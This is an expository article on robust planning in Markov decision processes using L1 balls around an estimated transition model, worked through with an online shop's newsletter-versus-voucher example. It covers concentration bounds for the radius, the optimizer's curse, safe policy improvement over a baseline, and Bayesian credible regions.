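# Robust planning over an L1 ball of transition models around a learned simulator

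## Planning with a simulator estimated from data

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. At each step, the system is in one of several states, a decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. If the decision maker knows those probabilities, standard methods will find the best way to act. Usually the probabilities have to be estimated from records, and standard methods ignore the errors in the estimates.

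Robust planning is one way to plan with an estimated model. The planner considers a set of models close enough to the estimate that the data do not rule them out, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The set is an L1 ball around the estimate, where L1 distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The obvious alternative is to optimise against the estimate alone. Much of the subject is about when robust planning does better than this alternative, and when either does better than keeping the current policy.

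### A shop and its customers

For example, an online shop might decide each month whether to send each registered customer its usual newsletter or a voucher. These two options are the actions, and the customer's state is either active or lapsed. An active customer brings in a margin of 10 in a newsletter month and 8 in a voucher month, because the voucher costs the shop 2. A lapsed customer brings in nothing and, to keep the arithmetic short, never comes back. The only unknown for each action is the probability that an active customer is still active a month later.

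In general, an MDP has S states, A actions, a reward r(s,a) between −R_max and R_max, a distribution over starting states, a transition model P, and a discount factor gamma. P(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. Gamma is usually below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The shop uses gamma = 0.9, so a unit of margin next month is worth 0.9 today.

A policy pi is a rule that assigns an action to each state or, if it is a randomised policy, a probability to each action. Its return rho(pi, P) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the policy runs in a system that follows P: the first reward, plus gamma times the second, plus gamma squared times the third, and so on. The value function v gives the same quantity state by state, and averaging v over the starting states gives the return. For a policy that picks one action in each state, v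 satisfies a recursion:

v(s) = r(s, pi(s)) + gamma × [sum over s' of P(s'|s, pi(s)) × v(s')]

Suppose the shop always sends the newsletter and 80% of active customers stay active each month. A lapsed customer has value 0, so v(active) = 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v(active), which gives v(active) = 10/0.28, or about 35.7. If vouchers keep 90% of customers active, always sending vouchers is worth 8/0.19, or about 42.1, so vouchers are the better choice on these figures.

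### From records to a simulator

The shop does not have those figures. The true model, P*, is out of reach, and all the shop has is a log. Say the log covers 1,200 customer-months with a newsletter, after which 960 customers were still active, and 80 customer-months with a voucher from a short trial, after which 72 were. The natural estimate is a share:

P-hat(s'|s,a) = (number of moves from s to s' after action a) / N(s,a)

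where N(s,a) is the number of times the log shows action a in state s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, derives this share as the maximum likelihood estimate, the distribution under which the observed moves are most probable. For the shop it gives 0.8 for newsletters and 0.9 for vouchers.

The model P-hat is called a simulator, or nominal model, because a planner can test policies in it without applying them to customers. In the basic case, it is a table of S × A × S probabilities. In many applications, rewards would also need to be estimated. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the planner knows the rewards and regard the extension to estimated rewards as straightforward.

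P-hat does not include the number of records behind each entry. The 0.9 for vouchers is based on 80 cases and the 0.8 for newsletters on 1,200, but the planner uses only the probabilities. Robust planning adds the missing information as a distance from P-hat.

The L1 distance between two distributions p and q is the sum, over all outcomes s', of the absolute difference |p(s') − q(s')|. If the simulator predicts that 90% of voucher customers stay and 10% lapse, but the true figures are 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability that must be shifted between outcomes to turn p into q, which is 0.2 in this example. This amount is also the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one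 event.

The planner now sets a radius e(s,a) for each state and action, the largest L1 error to allow for at that entry of the simulator. The uncertainty set (other authors say ambiguity set) contains every transition model P whose next-state distribution satisfies, at every state and action,

L1 distance between P(·|s,a) and P-hat(·|s,a) ≤ e(s,a)

Petrik and colleagues use a radius inversely proportional to the square root of N(s,a). Their formula gives a radius of about 0.1 for newsletters and 0.4 for vouchers, given the shop's counts and 95% confidence that P* lies in the set. So the set allows newsletter retention from 0.75 to 0.85 and voucher retention from 0.7 to 1, the maximum for a probability.

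### Two optimisation problems

The nominal problem takes the simulator as exact:

maximise rho(pi, P-hat) over all policies pi

Its solution is the nominal policy. The robust problem, or robust MDP, replaces the single model with the whole uncertainty set:

maximise, over all policies pi, the minimum of rho(pi, P) over all P in the set

For the shop the two problems have different answers.

| | Newsletter | Voucher |
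|---|---|---|
| Customer-months in the log, N(s,a) | 1,200 | 80 |
| Estimated chance of staying active | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Return in the simulator | 35.7 | 42.1 |
| Radius e(s,a) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lowest chance of staying within the radius | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Worst-case return | 30.8 | 21.6 |

The nominal policy sends vouchers and the robust policy sends newsletters. Which is better depends on P*, and the log doesn't have enough data to tell. If newsletters do keep 80% of customers, vouchers are better as long as they keep more than about 86%. That threshold is only a little over one standard error below the estimate of 90%, so the nominal planner could easily be wrong. Still, the robust policy probably earns less than the nominal one.

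Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) compare the robust problem to a zero-sum game that unfolds over time, in which the decision maker picks actions and an adversarial "nature" picks the worst plausible transition probabilities. In the formula, as Iyengar sets it out, the planner commits to a policy first, and the adversary sees that policy before choosing a model. The adversary is a device for computing a lower bound on the policy's return that holds under every model in the set, and therefore under P* if the set contains it. The shop does not have to assume that its customers are actually adversarial.

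In one version of the problem, the adversary chooses a distribution for each state and action once and keeps it. In another, it chooses again every time the same state and action come up. The fixed version looks closer to the shop's situation, where the true probabilities are constant but unknown. Iyengar proves that the worst-case return is the same in both versions for stationary policies, which treat a given state the same way at every date, so the planner can work with whichever version is easier. The equivalence does not extend to policies with memory. Against a fixed model, a planner who watches what happens can learn which model it is and adapt. A stationary policy can't do this, and Iyengar notes that stationary policies are then no longer optimal.

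### Rectangular sets

In the shop's uncertainty set, the adversary can push newsletter retention down to 0.75 and voucher retention down to 0.7 at the same time, because its choice for one action doesn't limit its choice for the other. Such a set is sa-rectangular, meaning that it is the product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. This property makes the problem much easier to solve. An uncertainty set built from an L1 ball with its own radius at each pair is always sa-rectangular.

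A set is s-rectangular if the independence holds only between states. Within a state, the adversary must choose the distributions for all actions together, before seeing which action the planner takes. Suppose the adversary had a total L1 budget of 0.4 across the two treatments of active customers. The shop could then hedge by sending vouchers to a random half of them, since lower retention with vouchers wouldn't affect the other half. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) point out in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy may have to be randomised under s-rectangular sets, while under sa-rectangular sets some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

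Without any rectangularity, the robust problem is NP-hard even for a planner who considers only stationary policies, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. With rectangularity, the recursion for the value function still works once a minimum is inserted, and computation stays feasible. But the assumption is less realistic, because it treats errors as independent when errors in a real model often share a cause. For example, a rival shop that opens next door might hurt retention under both treatments, in every customer segment, by similar amounts. A rectangular set cannot represent that link, so it also includes combinations of unfavorable errors that no single cause would produce. Iyengar calls the assumption "not always appropriate" and finds it especially troublesome over an infinite horizon.

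### The policy already in use

In most applications a policy is already running, and it generated much of the data. Petrik and colleagues have in mind companies, hospitals and investors, where a manager will not deploy an untested policy without some assurance about how it will perform against the current one. The current one is the baseline policy, written pi_B. A policy pi is safe if its expected return in the true system is at least that of the baseline:

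rho(pi, P*) ≥ rho(pi_B, P*)

If the shop's baseline is to send everyone the newsletter, the robust policy is trivially safe because it is the baseline. The voucher policy is safe exactly when true voucher retention is above the 86% threshold. The shop cannot check this directly because both sides of the inequality depend on the unknown P*. The methods in this literature therefore look for policies that are provably safe for every model in the uncertainty set, which guarantees safety under P* only if P* belongs to the set.

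This is a narrow sense of "safe". A policy that only matches a poor baseline is safe. The definition also concerns expected return, which is an average over possible outcomes, so a safe policy can still turn out badly in a single run. For example, a hospital could adopt a safe treatment rule and see a particular patient do worse than under the old rule. The definition also covers only what the reward measures. If the law forbids the shop to send vouchers to customers who have opted out of marketing, a policy that sends them anyway can still satisfy the inequality. The planner has to remove the forbidden action or add the rule as a separate constraint.

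### Where the ideas came from

Work on uncertain transition probabilities dates back at least to Silver's MIT thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). Satia and Lave, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), treated the problem as a game and gave variants of policy iteration, a standard MDP algorithm, for the worst and best cases. They also considered a Bayesian version. White and Eldeib, in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), used a finite list of linear inequalities to describe the possible distributions at each state and action. An L1 ball can be described this way. Iyengar later complained that the earlier authors had not explained how to construct such a set from data.

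The modern theory dates from the early 2000s, when two lines of work reached much of it independently. Nilim and El Ghaoui presented theirs at a conference in 2003, as *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), builds uncertainty sets from likelihood regions and entropy bounds, and shows that solving the robust problem over them takes almost no more computation than solving the ordinary one. Iyengar, whose 2002 report became a journal article in 2005, made rectangularity the central assumption and argued that the robust recursion has no justification without it. He acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had the computational results first, but believed that his analysis of L1 sets was new. He derived these sets as looser, simpler regions that enclose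 sets based on relative entropy, another measure of the difference between distributions.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem made the statistical interpretation of robust planning explicit in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (working paper 2010, journal article 2013). They use an observed history of the system to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance, then compute the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. The policy's true return is no lower than this worst-case return with at least the chosen confidence.

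*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a baseline, meaning a policy already in use, to the simulator and the L1 ball. They assume that the baseline's true return is known quite accurately because the baseline produced the data, and most of their methods accept a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its return exceeds the baseline's. Their 2016 paper drops this assumption and focuses on robust baseline regret, which compares the two policies under each model, then takes the worst case.

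## Why a policy optimised in the simulator can disappoint

In the shop's simulator, always sending vouchers earns 42.1 per active customer. The true figure could be much lower, for two reasons. First, an error in the estimated retention rate recurs every month, so a small error in a probability becomes a large error in the return. This compounding affects any policy evaluated in a simulator, even one picked at random. Second, the planner selected vouchers because their estimate was high, and the highest estimate is more likely than the rest to be too high.

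### How errors compound

Suppose vouchers keep 85% of active customers each month, rather than the 90% assumed in the simulator. If the error affected only the first month, it would reduce the return by 0.05 × 0.9 × 42.1, or about 1.9, because five more customers in a hundred would be lost by the next month and each is worth 42.1 in the simulator. But the error recurs in every month that a customer is active. At 85% retention, the expected discounted number of active months is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or 4.26. Multiplying 1.9 by 4.26 gives 8.1, the gap between the simulated return of 42.1 and the true return of 8/0.235, or 34.0.

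Petrik and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation as a lemma. Fix a policy pi, and let v* be its value function under P* and v-hat its value function under P-hat. To save space, write P*(s'|s) for the probability of moving from s to s' when pi picks the action. The rewards are the same in both models and cancel, so the recursion for the value function gives

v*(s) − v-hat(s) = gamma × [sum over s' of P*(s'|s) × v*(s') − P-hat(s'|s) × v-hat(s')]

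Adding and subtracting P*(s'|s) × v-hat(s') inside the sum splits the gap in two:

v*(s) − v-hat(s) = d(s) + gamma × [sum over s' of P*(s'|s) × (v*(s') − v-hat(s'))]

where d(s) = gamma × [sum over s' of (P*(s'|s) − P-hat(s'|s)) × v-hat(s')]

The quantity d(s) is the effect of getting one transition wrong, assuming the simulator's values are right from then on. For the shop it is −1.9. The rest of the gap is the same gap one step later, discounted. This is the usual recursion for a value function, with d in place of the reward, so the gap exactly equals the expected discounted sum of d over the states that pi visits in the true system.

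The bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which in this case says that a sum of products is no larger than the sum of the absolute values of one factor times the largest absolute value of the other. Applied to d(s), it gives

|d(s)| ≤ gamma × e(s, pi(s)) × (largest absolute value of v-hat)

Each reward is at most R_max in absolute value, so each value is at most R_max × (1 + gamma + gamma² + ...), which equals R_max/(1 − gamma). One factor of 1/(1 − gamma) comes from this bound, because a single wrong transition can affect all future rewards.

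Summing over time gives the other factor. If s_t is the state at step t in the true system,

|rho(pi, P*) − rho(pi, P-hat)| ≤ gamma R_max/(1 − gamma) × [expected sum over t of gamma^t × e(s_t, pi(s_t))]

The weights 1, gamma, gamma² and so on add up to 1/(1 − gamma). The sum is therefore 1/(1 − gamma) times an average radius, in which each state counts according to the occupancy distribution, the discounted share of time that pi spends there. With e-bar(pi) for this average, the lemma becomes

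|rho(pi, P*) − rho(pi, P-hat)| ≤ gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × e-bar(pi)

One factor measures how much a wrong transition can reduce the return, and the other measures how often the policy is exposed to one. Their product is 100 at gamma = 0.9 and 10,000 at gamma = 0.99.

The occupancy distribution here is the true one, which the planner doesn't know. But the lemma is symmetric in the two models, so the planner can swap them and use the occupancy distribution in the simulator instead. If we compare P* with another model in the ball, the bound doubles, because the two can each be e(s,a) away from P-hat on opposite sides, and so 2e(s,a) apart.

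The bound is loose even in easy cases. For the shop's voucher policy, with R_max = 10 and the radius equal to the actual L1 error of 0.1, the version with the sum over time gives 0.9 × 100 × 0.1 × 4.26, or about 38, but the real gap is 8.1. Much of the looseness comes from R_max/(1 − gamma), which allows a customer to be worth 100 when no customer on vouchers is worth more than 42.1 in the simulator.

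### How much the nominal policy can lose

The lemma is about one fixed policy. To bound the loss from choosing the wrong policy, write pi* for the truly optimal policy and pi_sim for the nominal one. The performance loss of pi_sim is rho(pi*, P*) − rho(pi_sim, P*), and adding and subtracting both policies' simulated returns gives

loss = [rho(pi*, P*) − rho(pi*, P-hat)] + [rho(pi*, P-hat) − rho(pi_sim, P-hat)] + [rho(pi_sim, P-hat) − rho(pi_sim, P*)]

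The bracket in the middle is never positive, because pi_sim has the highest return in the simulator. The outer brackets each compare a single policy across the two models, which is what the lemma covers. Therefore

loss ≤ gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × [e-bar(pi*) + e-bar(pi_sim)]

An average radius cannot exceed the largest radius, so

loss ≤ 2 gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × (largest e(s,a))

Petrik and colleagues state this last line as a theorem about the nominal policy, and Chow and colleagues gave the same bound a year earlier. Both add that the nominal policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

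The theorem's bound is often too loose to be useful. Two returns can never differ by more than 2R_max/(1 − gamma), so the bound adds information only if the largest radius is below (1 − gamma)/gamma, which is 0.11 at gamma = 0.9 and 0.01 at gamma = 0.99. The shop's radius for vouchers is 0.4, which gives a bound of 720, although the shop's return can't exceed 100. Because the theorem uses the largest radius, a single action that the log hardly covers can make the bound too loose to be useful, even in a state that no sensible policy would visit.

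The line before it is more informative. It says that the loss depends on the errors in two places: where the optimal policy goes, and where the nominal policy goes. The planner can do nothing about the optimal policy's route. The nominal policy's route is the planner's own choice, and nominal planning makes that choice without looking at the radii. If an error makes some rarely tried action look good, the nominal policy will go there, and it will spend its time where the simulator is least reliable. (Robust planning counts the radius against an action before choosing it.)

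In the shop, suppose newsletters keep 80% of customers, as estimated, but vouchers also keep only 80%. Vouchers then earn 28.6, which is 13.5 less than predicted in the simulator. The shop loses only 7.1 by choosing vouchers over newsletters, because newsletters would have earned 35.7. The disappointment exceeds the loss by 6.4, the margin by which vouchers beat newsletters in the simulator. A policy can therefore earn much less than predicted and still be the best one available.

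The simulator can also underrate a policy. If vouchers truly keep 90% but the trial had suggested 80%, the shop would stay with newsletters and give up 6.4 per customer. Newsletters would perform as predicted, so the shop would not be disappointed and would have no reason to reconsider vouchers. Deployment therefore reveals only the errors that made the chosen policy look better than it is.

### Ten actions that look better than they are

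A one-step example shows the effect of selection without errors compounding over time. A planner knows that one action succeeds with probability 0.6. Ten other actions each succeed with probability 0.5, but the planner doesn't know this and has tried each of them ten times. The nominal planner treats the observed success rates as exact and picks the action with the highest success rate.

Each of the ten alternatives has a 17.2% chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten tries, which would make it look better than 0.6. The chance that none of them does is 0.828 to the tenth power, or 15%, so the nominal planner abandons the better action about 85% of the time. With only one alternative, also tried ten times, the figure would be 17%. Each estimate is just as accurate with ten alternatives as with one, but there are more chances for one of them to be too high.

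| | 10 tries each | 100 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed rate of the best-looking of the ten | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Chance that the nominal planner abandons the better action | 85% | 16% |
| Average true success rate of the nominal choice | 0.515 | 0.584 |

These figures assume that the planner keeps the known action in a tie. If it switched instead, it would abandon the known action 99% of the time with ten tries and 25% with a hundred. Either way, the mistake becomes rarer as data accumulate and disappears with enough tries of every action.

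When the planner does switch after ten tries, the action it chooses has an observed success rate of 0.76 on average and a true rate of 0.5. The L1 error is therefore more than 0.5 for the one action the policy takes. The typical error across the ten actions is much smaller, since most of them have observed rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

The overestimate grows when a task has several stages. Suppose a task has three, each offering a choice like this one with separate records, and the planner must succeed at all of them. After ten tries of each unknown action, the nominal planner's predicted success rate for the whole task is about 40%, but its true rate is about 14%. Using the known action at every stage would succeed 22% of the time. The predicted rate is 1.4 times the true rate at a single stage and about three times the true rate over all three.

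### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the selection effect in decision analysis. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option and trusts its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Although each estimate is unbiased, choosing the largest introduces a bias that grows with the number of options, to about 1.54 standard deviations for ten and 2.04 for thirty.

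The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are close together. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that expected disappointment falls from 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart to 0.07 when they are three apart, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98%. The original 2006 paper had put the disappointment at a separation of one at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation. The effect therefore shrinks more slowly as the options separate than the 2006 paper suggested, although a wrong choice between close options loses little value.

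As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment. The decision maker starts with a prior belief about how good options of this kind usually are and moves each estimate towards it, by more when there is less data. In the ten-action example, a planner might start with a prior equivalent to 20 tries, half of them successful. Seven successes in ten then give an adjusted rate of 17/30, or 0.57, and the planner stays with the known action. An unknown action would need at least nine successes for its adjusted rate to exceed 0.6, and the chance that at least one of the ten achieves this is about 10%.

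Bayesian adjustment works here because the prior is close to the truth. A planner who initially assumes that every success rate is equally likely would estimate a rate of 8/12, or 0.67, after seven successes in ten trials, and would switch as often as the nominal planner, 85% of the time. The adjustment requires knowledge about the options that a planner with a new system may not have.

### The same effects in a real customer file

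In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2007) measured both effects in an MDP built from the records of a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. At each mailing date, the company decides whether to send a customer a catalogue. The state is one of 64 combinations of how recently and how often the customer has bought, and how much they have spent. The researchers treated the full file of 164 million observations as the true system and smaller random samples as a planner's data.

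For a fixed policy, compounding alone creates a slight upward bias in the estimated return. In the shop example, if true voucher retention is 0.85, an estimate of 0.90 gives a return of 42.1 and an estimate of 0.80 gives 28.6. These average 35.3, more than the true 34.0, because the return rises more steeply as retention approaches 1. In the catalogue data, with about 1.6 million observations and gamma = 0.98, the bias was small, averaging 0.4% of the value of the company's historical policy, while the standard deviation of the estimate was 3.3%. At gamma = 0.996 the bias reached 2.4%.

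When Mannor and colleagues optimised the policy, using a sample of the same size and the same gamma of 0.98, the estimated value of the nominal policy was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum, some fifteen times the bias for the fixed policy. The error was roughly $2.10 per customer. The historical policy was worth $28.54 and the best possible policy $33.59, so the error was about two fifths of the available improvement. The sample had 1.6 million observations for 64 states and two actions, far more data than the shop has.

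The usual fix is to split the data, computing the policy from one part and estimating its value with a new model built from the other. A lucky run of purchases in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second, so the selection no longer inflates the estimate. Mannor and colleagues recommend this, but it corrects only the estimate. The policy is still fitted to the errors that made it look good, and it is now computed from less data. In their tests with a fifth of the file, policies lost around 1% of the optimal value, and they doubt that any general procedure could remove this loss.

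Splitting also requires the errors in the two parts to be independent. That is reasonable when P-hat is a table of observed shares. It fails when both models rely on the same wrong assumption, for example that the response to a catalogue rises linearly with past spending. Both models will then be wrong in the same direction, so the second will not reveal the first one's error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that this problem is common in practice. It reviews 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement with an estimated model, and 35 used the same model that had produced the policy. Only four split the sample. A common defence was that the model predicted well on new data, but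 such a test mostly covers decisions like those in the log, and the optimised policy makes different ones.

To see how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, for which published studies report employment gains of 22% to 75%. In their simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated a gain of about 60%, and repeating the analysis gave similar results. Their theoretical examples show that splitting the sample may not help even when the model family contains the true model. Flexible models need some smoothing to avoid fitting noise, and the smoothing introduces an error shared by the models fitted to each half.

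This doesn't show that the published refugee gains are false. One of the teams behind them has started to compute estimates that don't depend on a model of outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising. Refugee assignment is a one-time decision with many characteristics per person, so the 60% does not carry over to a small MDP with a table of counts. The catalogue data are the better guide for that case.

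## Setting the size and shape of the L1 ball from data

The guarantee of a robust policy depends on the radius e(s,a). If the radius is too small, P* may lie outside the ball and the guarantee may fail. If it is too large, the worst model in the ball is much worse than any model that is plausible given the data, so the planner rejects good actions unnecessarily.

### A radius from the sample count

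The standard radius comes from an inequality that Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues published in *Inequalities for the L1 Deviation of the Empirical Distribution* (2003). Suppose the N(s,a) next states on record for one state-action pair are independent draws from P*(·|s,a). Then, for any e above 0,

probability that the L1 distance between P-hat(·|s,a) and P*(·|s,a) is at least e ≤ (2^S − 2) × exp(−N(s,a) × e²/2)

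*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives a short proof. As noted earlier, half the L1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. An event here is a set Q of next states, so the L1 distance reaches e only if P-hat overestimates the probability of some Q by at least e/2.

For a single Q fixed in advance, P-hat(Q) is the share of the draws that landed in Q. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share exceeds the true probability of Q by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²), which is exp(−Ne²/2) when t = e/2.

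The last step uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. There are 2^S sets of next states, but the probabilities of the empty set and the full set can't be overestimated, which leaves 2^S − 2 sets to sum over.

The planner needs the ball to hold at every state and action, so a second union bound goes over the S × A pairs. If each pair may fail with probability δ/(SA), where δ is the failure probability delta, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S, setting the bound equal to δ/(SA) and solving for e gives

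e(s,a) = sqrt( (2/N(s,a)) × log(S × A × 2^S/δ) )

with the natural logarithm. The shop has two states and two actions, so at δ = 0.05 the formula gives 0.098 for newsletters and 0.38 for vouchers, which earlier calculations rounded to 0.1 and 0.4.

The guarantee means that if the shop could gather many logs of the same size from the same customers, at most 5% of them would produce a ball that does not contain P*. The derivation treats N(s,a) as fixed in advance, but in a log of trajectories, the number of visits to a state can depend on earlier outcomes. A fully rigorous version needs another union bound over the possible counts, which adds a logarithmic term.

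### Why the number of states enters

The logarithm turns 2^S into S × log 2, so the radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. With more next states, there are more events whose probability the data might overstate.

The bound's growth with the square root of S partly reflects real error. If P* spreads evenly over S next states, the average L1 error of the estimate is about sqrt(0.64 × (S − 1)/N), which grows at the same rate. But if P* puts nearly all its probability on two or three next states, the real error is much smaller, and the formula does not account for this. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) prove tighter bounds for relative entropy, with the largest gains when there are many outcomes, and use them to tighten the L1 bounds too.

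For a fixed radius, the samples needed per pair grow about linearly with S. The number of pairs also grows with S, so the whole data set has to grow about quadratically, as Petrik and Russell point out.

### The numbers for 36 states and 4 actions

Take a problem with 36 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05. It has 144 state-action pairs. The logarithm is log(144/0.05) + 36 × log 2, or 7.97 + 24.95 = 32.92, and doubling it gives

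e(s,a) = sqrt(65.8/N(s,a))

| Samples per pair | Samples in all | Radius | Probability the adversary can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,304 | 2 (formula: 2.03) | all of it |
| 17 | 2,448 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 14,400 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 144,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 6,600 | 950,400 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the ball contains every distribution when there are 16 or fewer samples per pair. The adversary can then send the system to the worst state after any action. Since all actions have the same worst-case future, the robust planner picks the one with the highest immediate reward, and the 2,304 records do not affect the policy.

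The seventeenth sample changes little, because the adversary can still redirect 98% of the probability. A radius of 0.1 takes about 6,600 samples per pair, or 950,000 in total if they are spread evenly, which they won't be in a real log.

About three quarters of the 65.8 comes from the term 2^S. The confidence level matters much less, since going from 95% to 99.9% raises the constant only to 73.7, which adds 12% to the data needed. Accepting more risk therefore shrinks the ball only a little, and a planner who wants a smaller one does better to avoid the 2^S term.

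### Pairs with no data

If N(s,a) = 0, the formula divides by zero and P-hat is undefined. The usual convention is to set the radius to 2. Any distribution can then serve as the centre, because a ball of radius 2 around it contains every distribution.

If the shop had never tried vouchers, the adversary would let every customer lapse after the first voucher, so the worst-case return of vouchers would be 8, a single month's margin. The robust policy would send newsletters. A nominal planner would have to guess a retention rate, and its policy would depend on that guess. Vouchers would be worth 14.5 in the simulator at 50% retention, less than newsletters, and 55 at 95%, much more than newsletters.

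The robust planner's answer is cautious, but it at least follows from a stated rule. Under this rule, the planner almost never chooses an untried action when a tried one is available, however promising it might look to an expert.

### Using what the planner already knows

In many systems, only a few next states can follow a given state. A robot on a grid of 36 cells can reach at most five cells in one move, its own and its four neighbours. If these cells are known in advance, the proof has to cover only subsets of those five, so 2^5 replaces 2^36. The constant falls from 65.8 to 22.9, and a radius of 0.1 requires about 2,300 samples per pair instead of 6,600.

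A second and possibly larger gain is that the adversary can now move probability only to the worst of five neighbouring cells, whereas before it could choose the worst cell anywhere on the grid.

This works only if the other transitions are impossible. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell made the standard ball less cautious by ruling out every next state that was missing from the data, a change they say was inspired by Good-Turing bounds. Treating unseen next states as impossible is a much stronger assumption. A next state with probability 0.01 has a 45% chance of never appearing in 80 samples. If it doesn't appear, the shrunken set no longer contains P*, and if that state is a disaster, the plan won't guard against it. The rule also fails at N = 0, where it excludes every next state.

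The L1 ball can also be smaller if the order of the states by value is known in advance. Suppose value falls steadily from state 1 to state 36, as it might when the states are stages of a worsening illness. Petrik and Russell show that the adversary's problem then involves only about S events, each of the form "state k or worse", and that S can replace 2^S in the formula for the radius. For the 36-state problem, the constant becomes 23.1, about the same as with five possible next states. The planning algorithm must also enforce the assumed order in the value functions it computes. Petrik and Russell derived this set mainly to see how much a better inequality could help, and in their tests they applied it even where the order was not guaranteed.

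The error function need not come from a sample count at all. Petrik and colleagues allow it to come from specific properties of the domain. The shop knows that lapsed customers never return, so the radius for lapsed customers is 0 and the union bound has to cover only two pairs instead of four. (A planner may also want to widen a radius for errors that no sample count measures, such as a change in customers' habits since the log was made.)

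### Bayesian credible regions

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible distribution, so it assumes the largest variance a share can have. A Bayesian planner instead uses the log to update a prior over transition models. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible P* given the data. The ball is then a credible region, meaning that it contains P* with a stated posterior probability.

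Petrik and Russell centre the ball on the posterior mean and choose the smallest radius that leaves at most δ/(SA) of the posterior probability outside. This radius has no closed formula, so they compute it by sampling:

1. Draw many distributions for the pair (s,a) from the posterior and average them to get the centre.
2. Compute the L1 distance of each draw from the centre and sort the distances.
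3. Take as the radius the distance that a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws do not exceed.

With a uniform prior on the retention rate, the ball for the shop's vouchers has its centre at 0.89 and a radius of about 0.18, less than half the 0.38 from Weissman's inequality. The lowest plausible retention rate rises from about 0.7 to 0.8. The worst-case return rises from 22 to 29 for vouchers and from 31 to 33 for newsletters. The robust policy still sends newsletters, but their worst-case return is now only slightly higher than that of vouchers.

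Most of this gain comes from the posterior accounting for the fact that retention near 90% varies less from sample to sample than retention near 50%. The same kind of prior is less helpful when there are many next states. A uniform prior acts like one extra observation of each next state. In the 36-state problem, a state-action pair with 36 real observations would therefore have a centre halfway between the observed shares and the uniform distribution, even if the real system only moves to two or three states.

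Priors help most when they link different parts of the model. In an inventory problem that Petrik and Russell tested, the only unknown was average demand, so every sale helped to estimate it, whatever the stock level. Planning with the credible ball was much less cautious in this problem than planning with the standard one. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark about swimming against a current, they used a uniform prior over all states, and the credible ball was only slightly better.

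The number of samples needed to set the radius grows with the number of pairs. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 distributions per pair. With 144 pairs and δ = 0.05, only one draw in 2,880 should fall outside the ball, so 1,000 draws usually contain none of the cases that determine the radius. Setting it this way would take many thousands of draws per pair.

The Bayesian guarantee also has a different meaning. The log is fixed and P* is random, so the 95% is a posterior probability given this log. If the prior gives almost no weight to models like P*, the ball can be small and exclude P*, even though its posterior probability is 95%.

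### Why the true model does not have to be in the set

All the sets so far are confidence regions or their Bayesian counterparts, so they contain P* with high probability. This is sufficient for a valid lower bound, but not necessary.

Let v-hat now stand for the robust value function of the chosen policy pi, computed with the worst distribution in the set at each state, and let v be the true value function of pi. Suppose that at each state the set contains at least one distribution whose average of v-hat over the next states is no higher than the average under P*. The worst distribution in the set then gives an average at least as low, so

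v-hat(s) ≤ r(s, pi(s)) + gamma × [sum over s' of P*(s'|s, pi(s)) × v-hat(s')]

The true value v(s) satisfies the same recursion with an equals sign and v in place of v-hat. Subtracting one from the other gives

v-hat(s) − v(s) ≤ gamma × [sum over s' of P*(s'|s, pi(s)) × (v-hat(s') − v(s'))]

Let D be the largest difference v-hat(s) − v(s) over all states. The right-hand side is at most gamma × D, so D ≤ gamma × D. Since gamma is below 1, D can't be positive. So v-hat never exceeds v, and the robust return is a valid lower bound even if P* lies outside the set.

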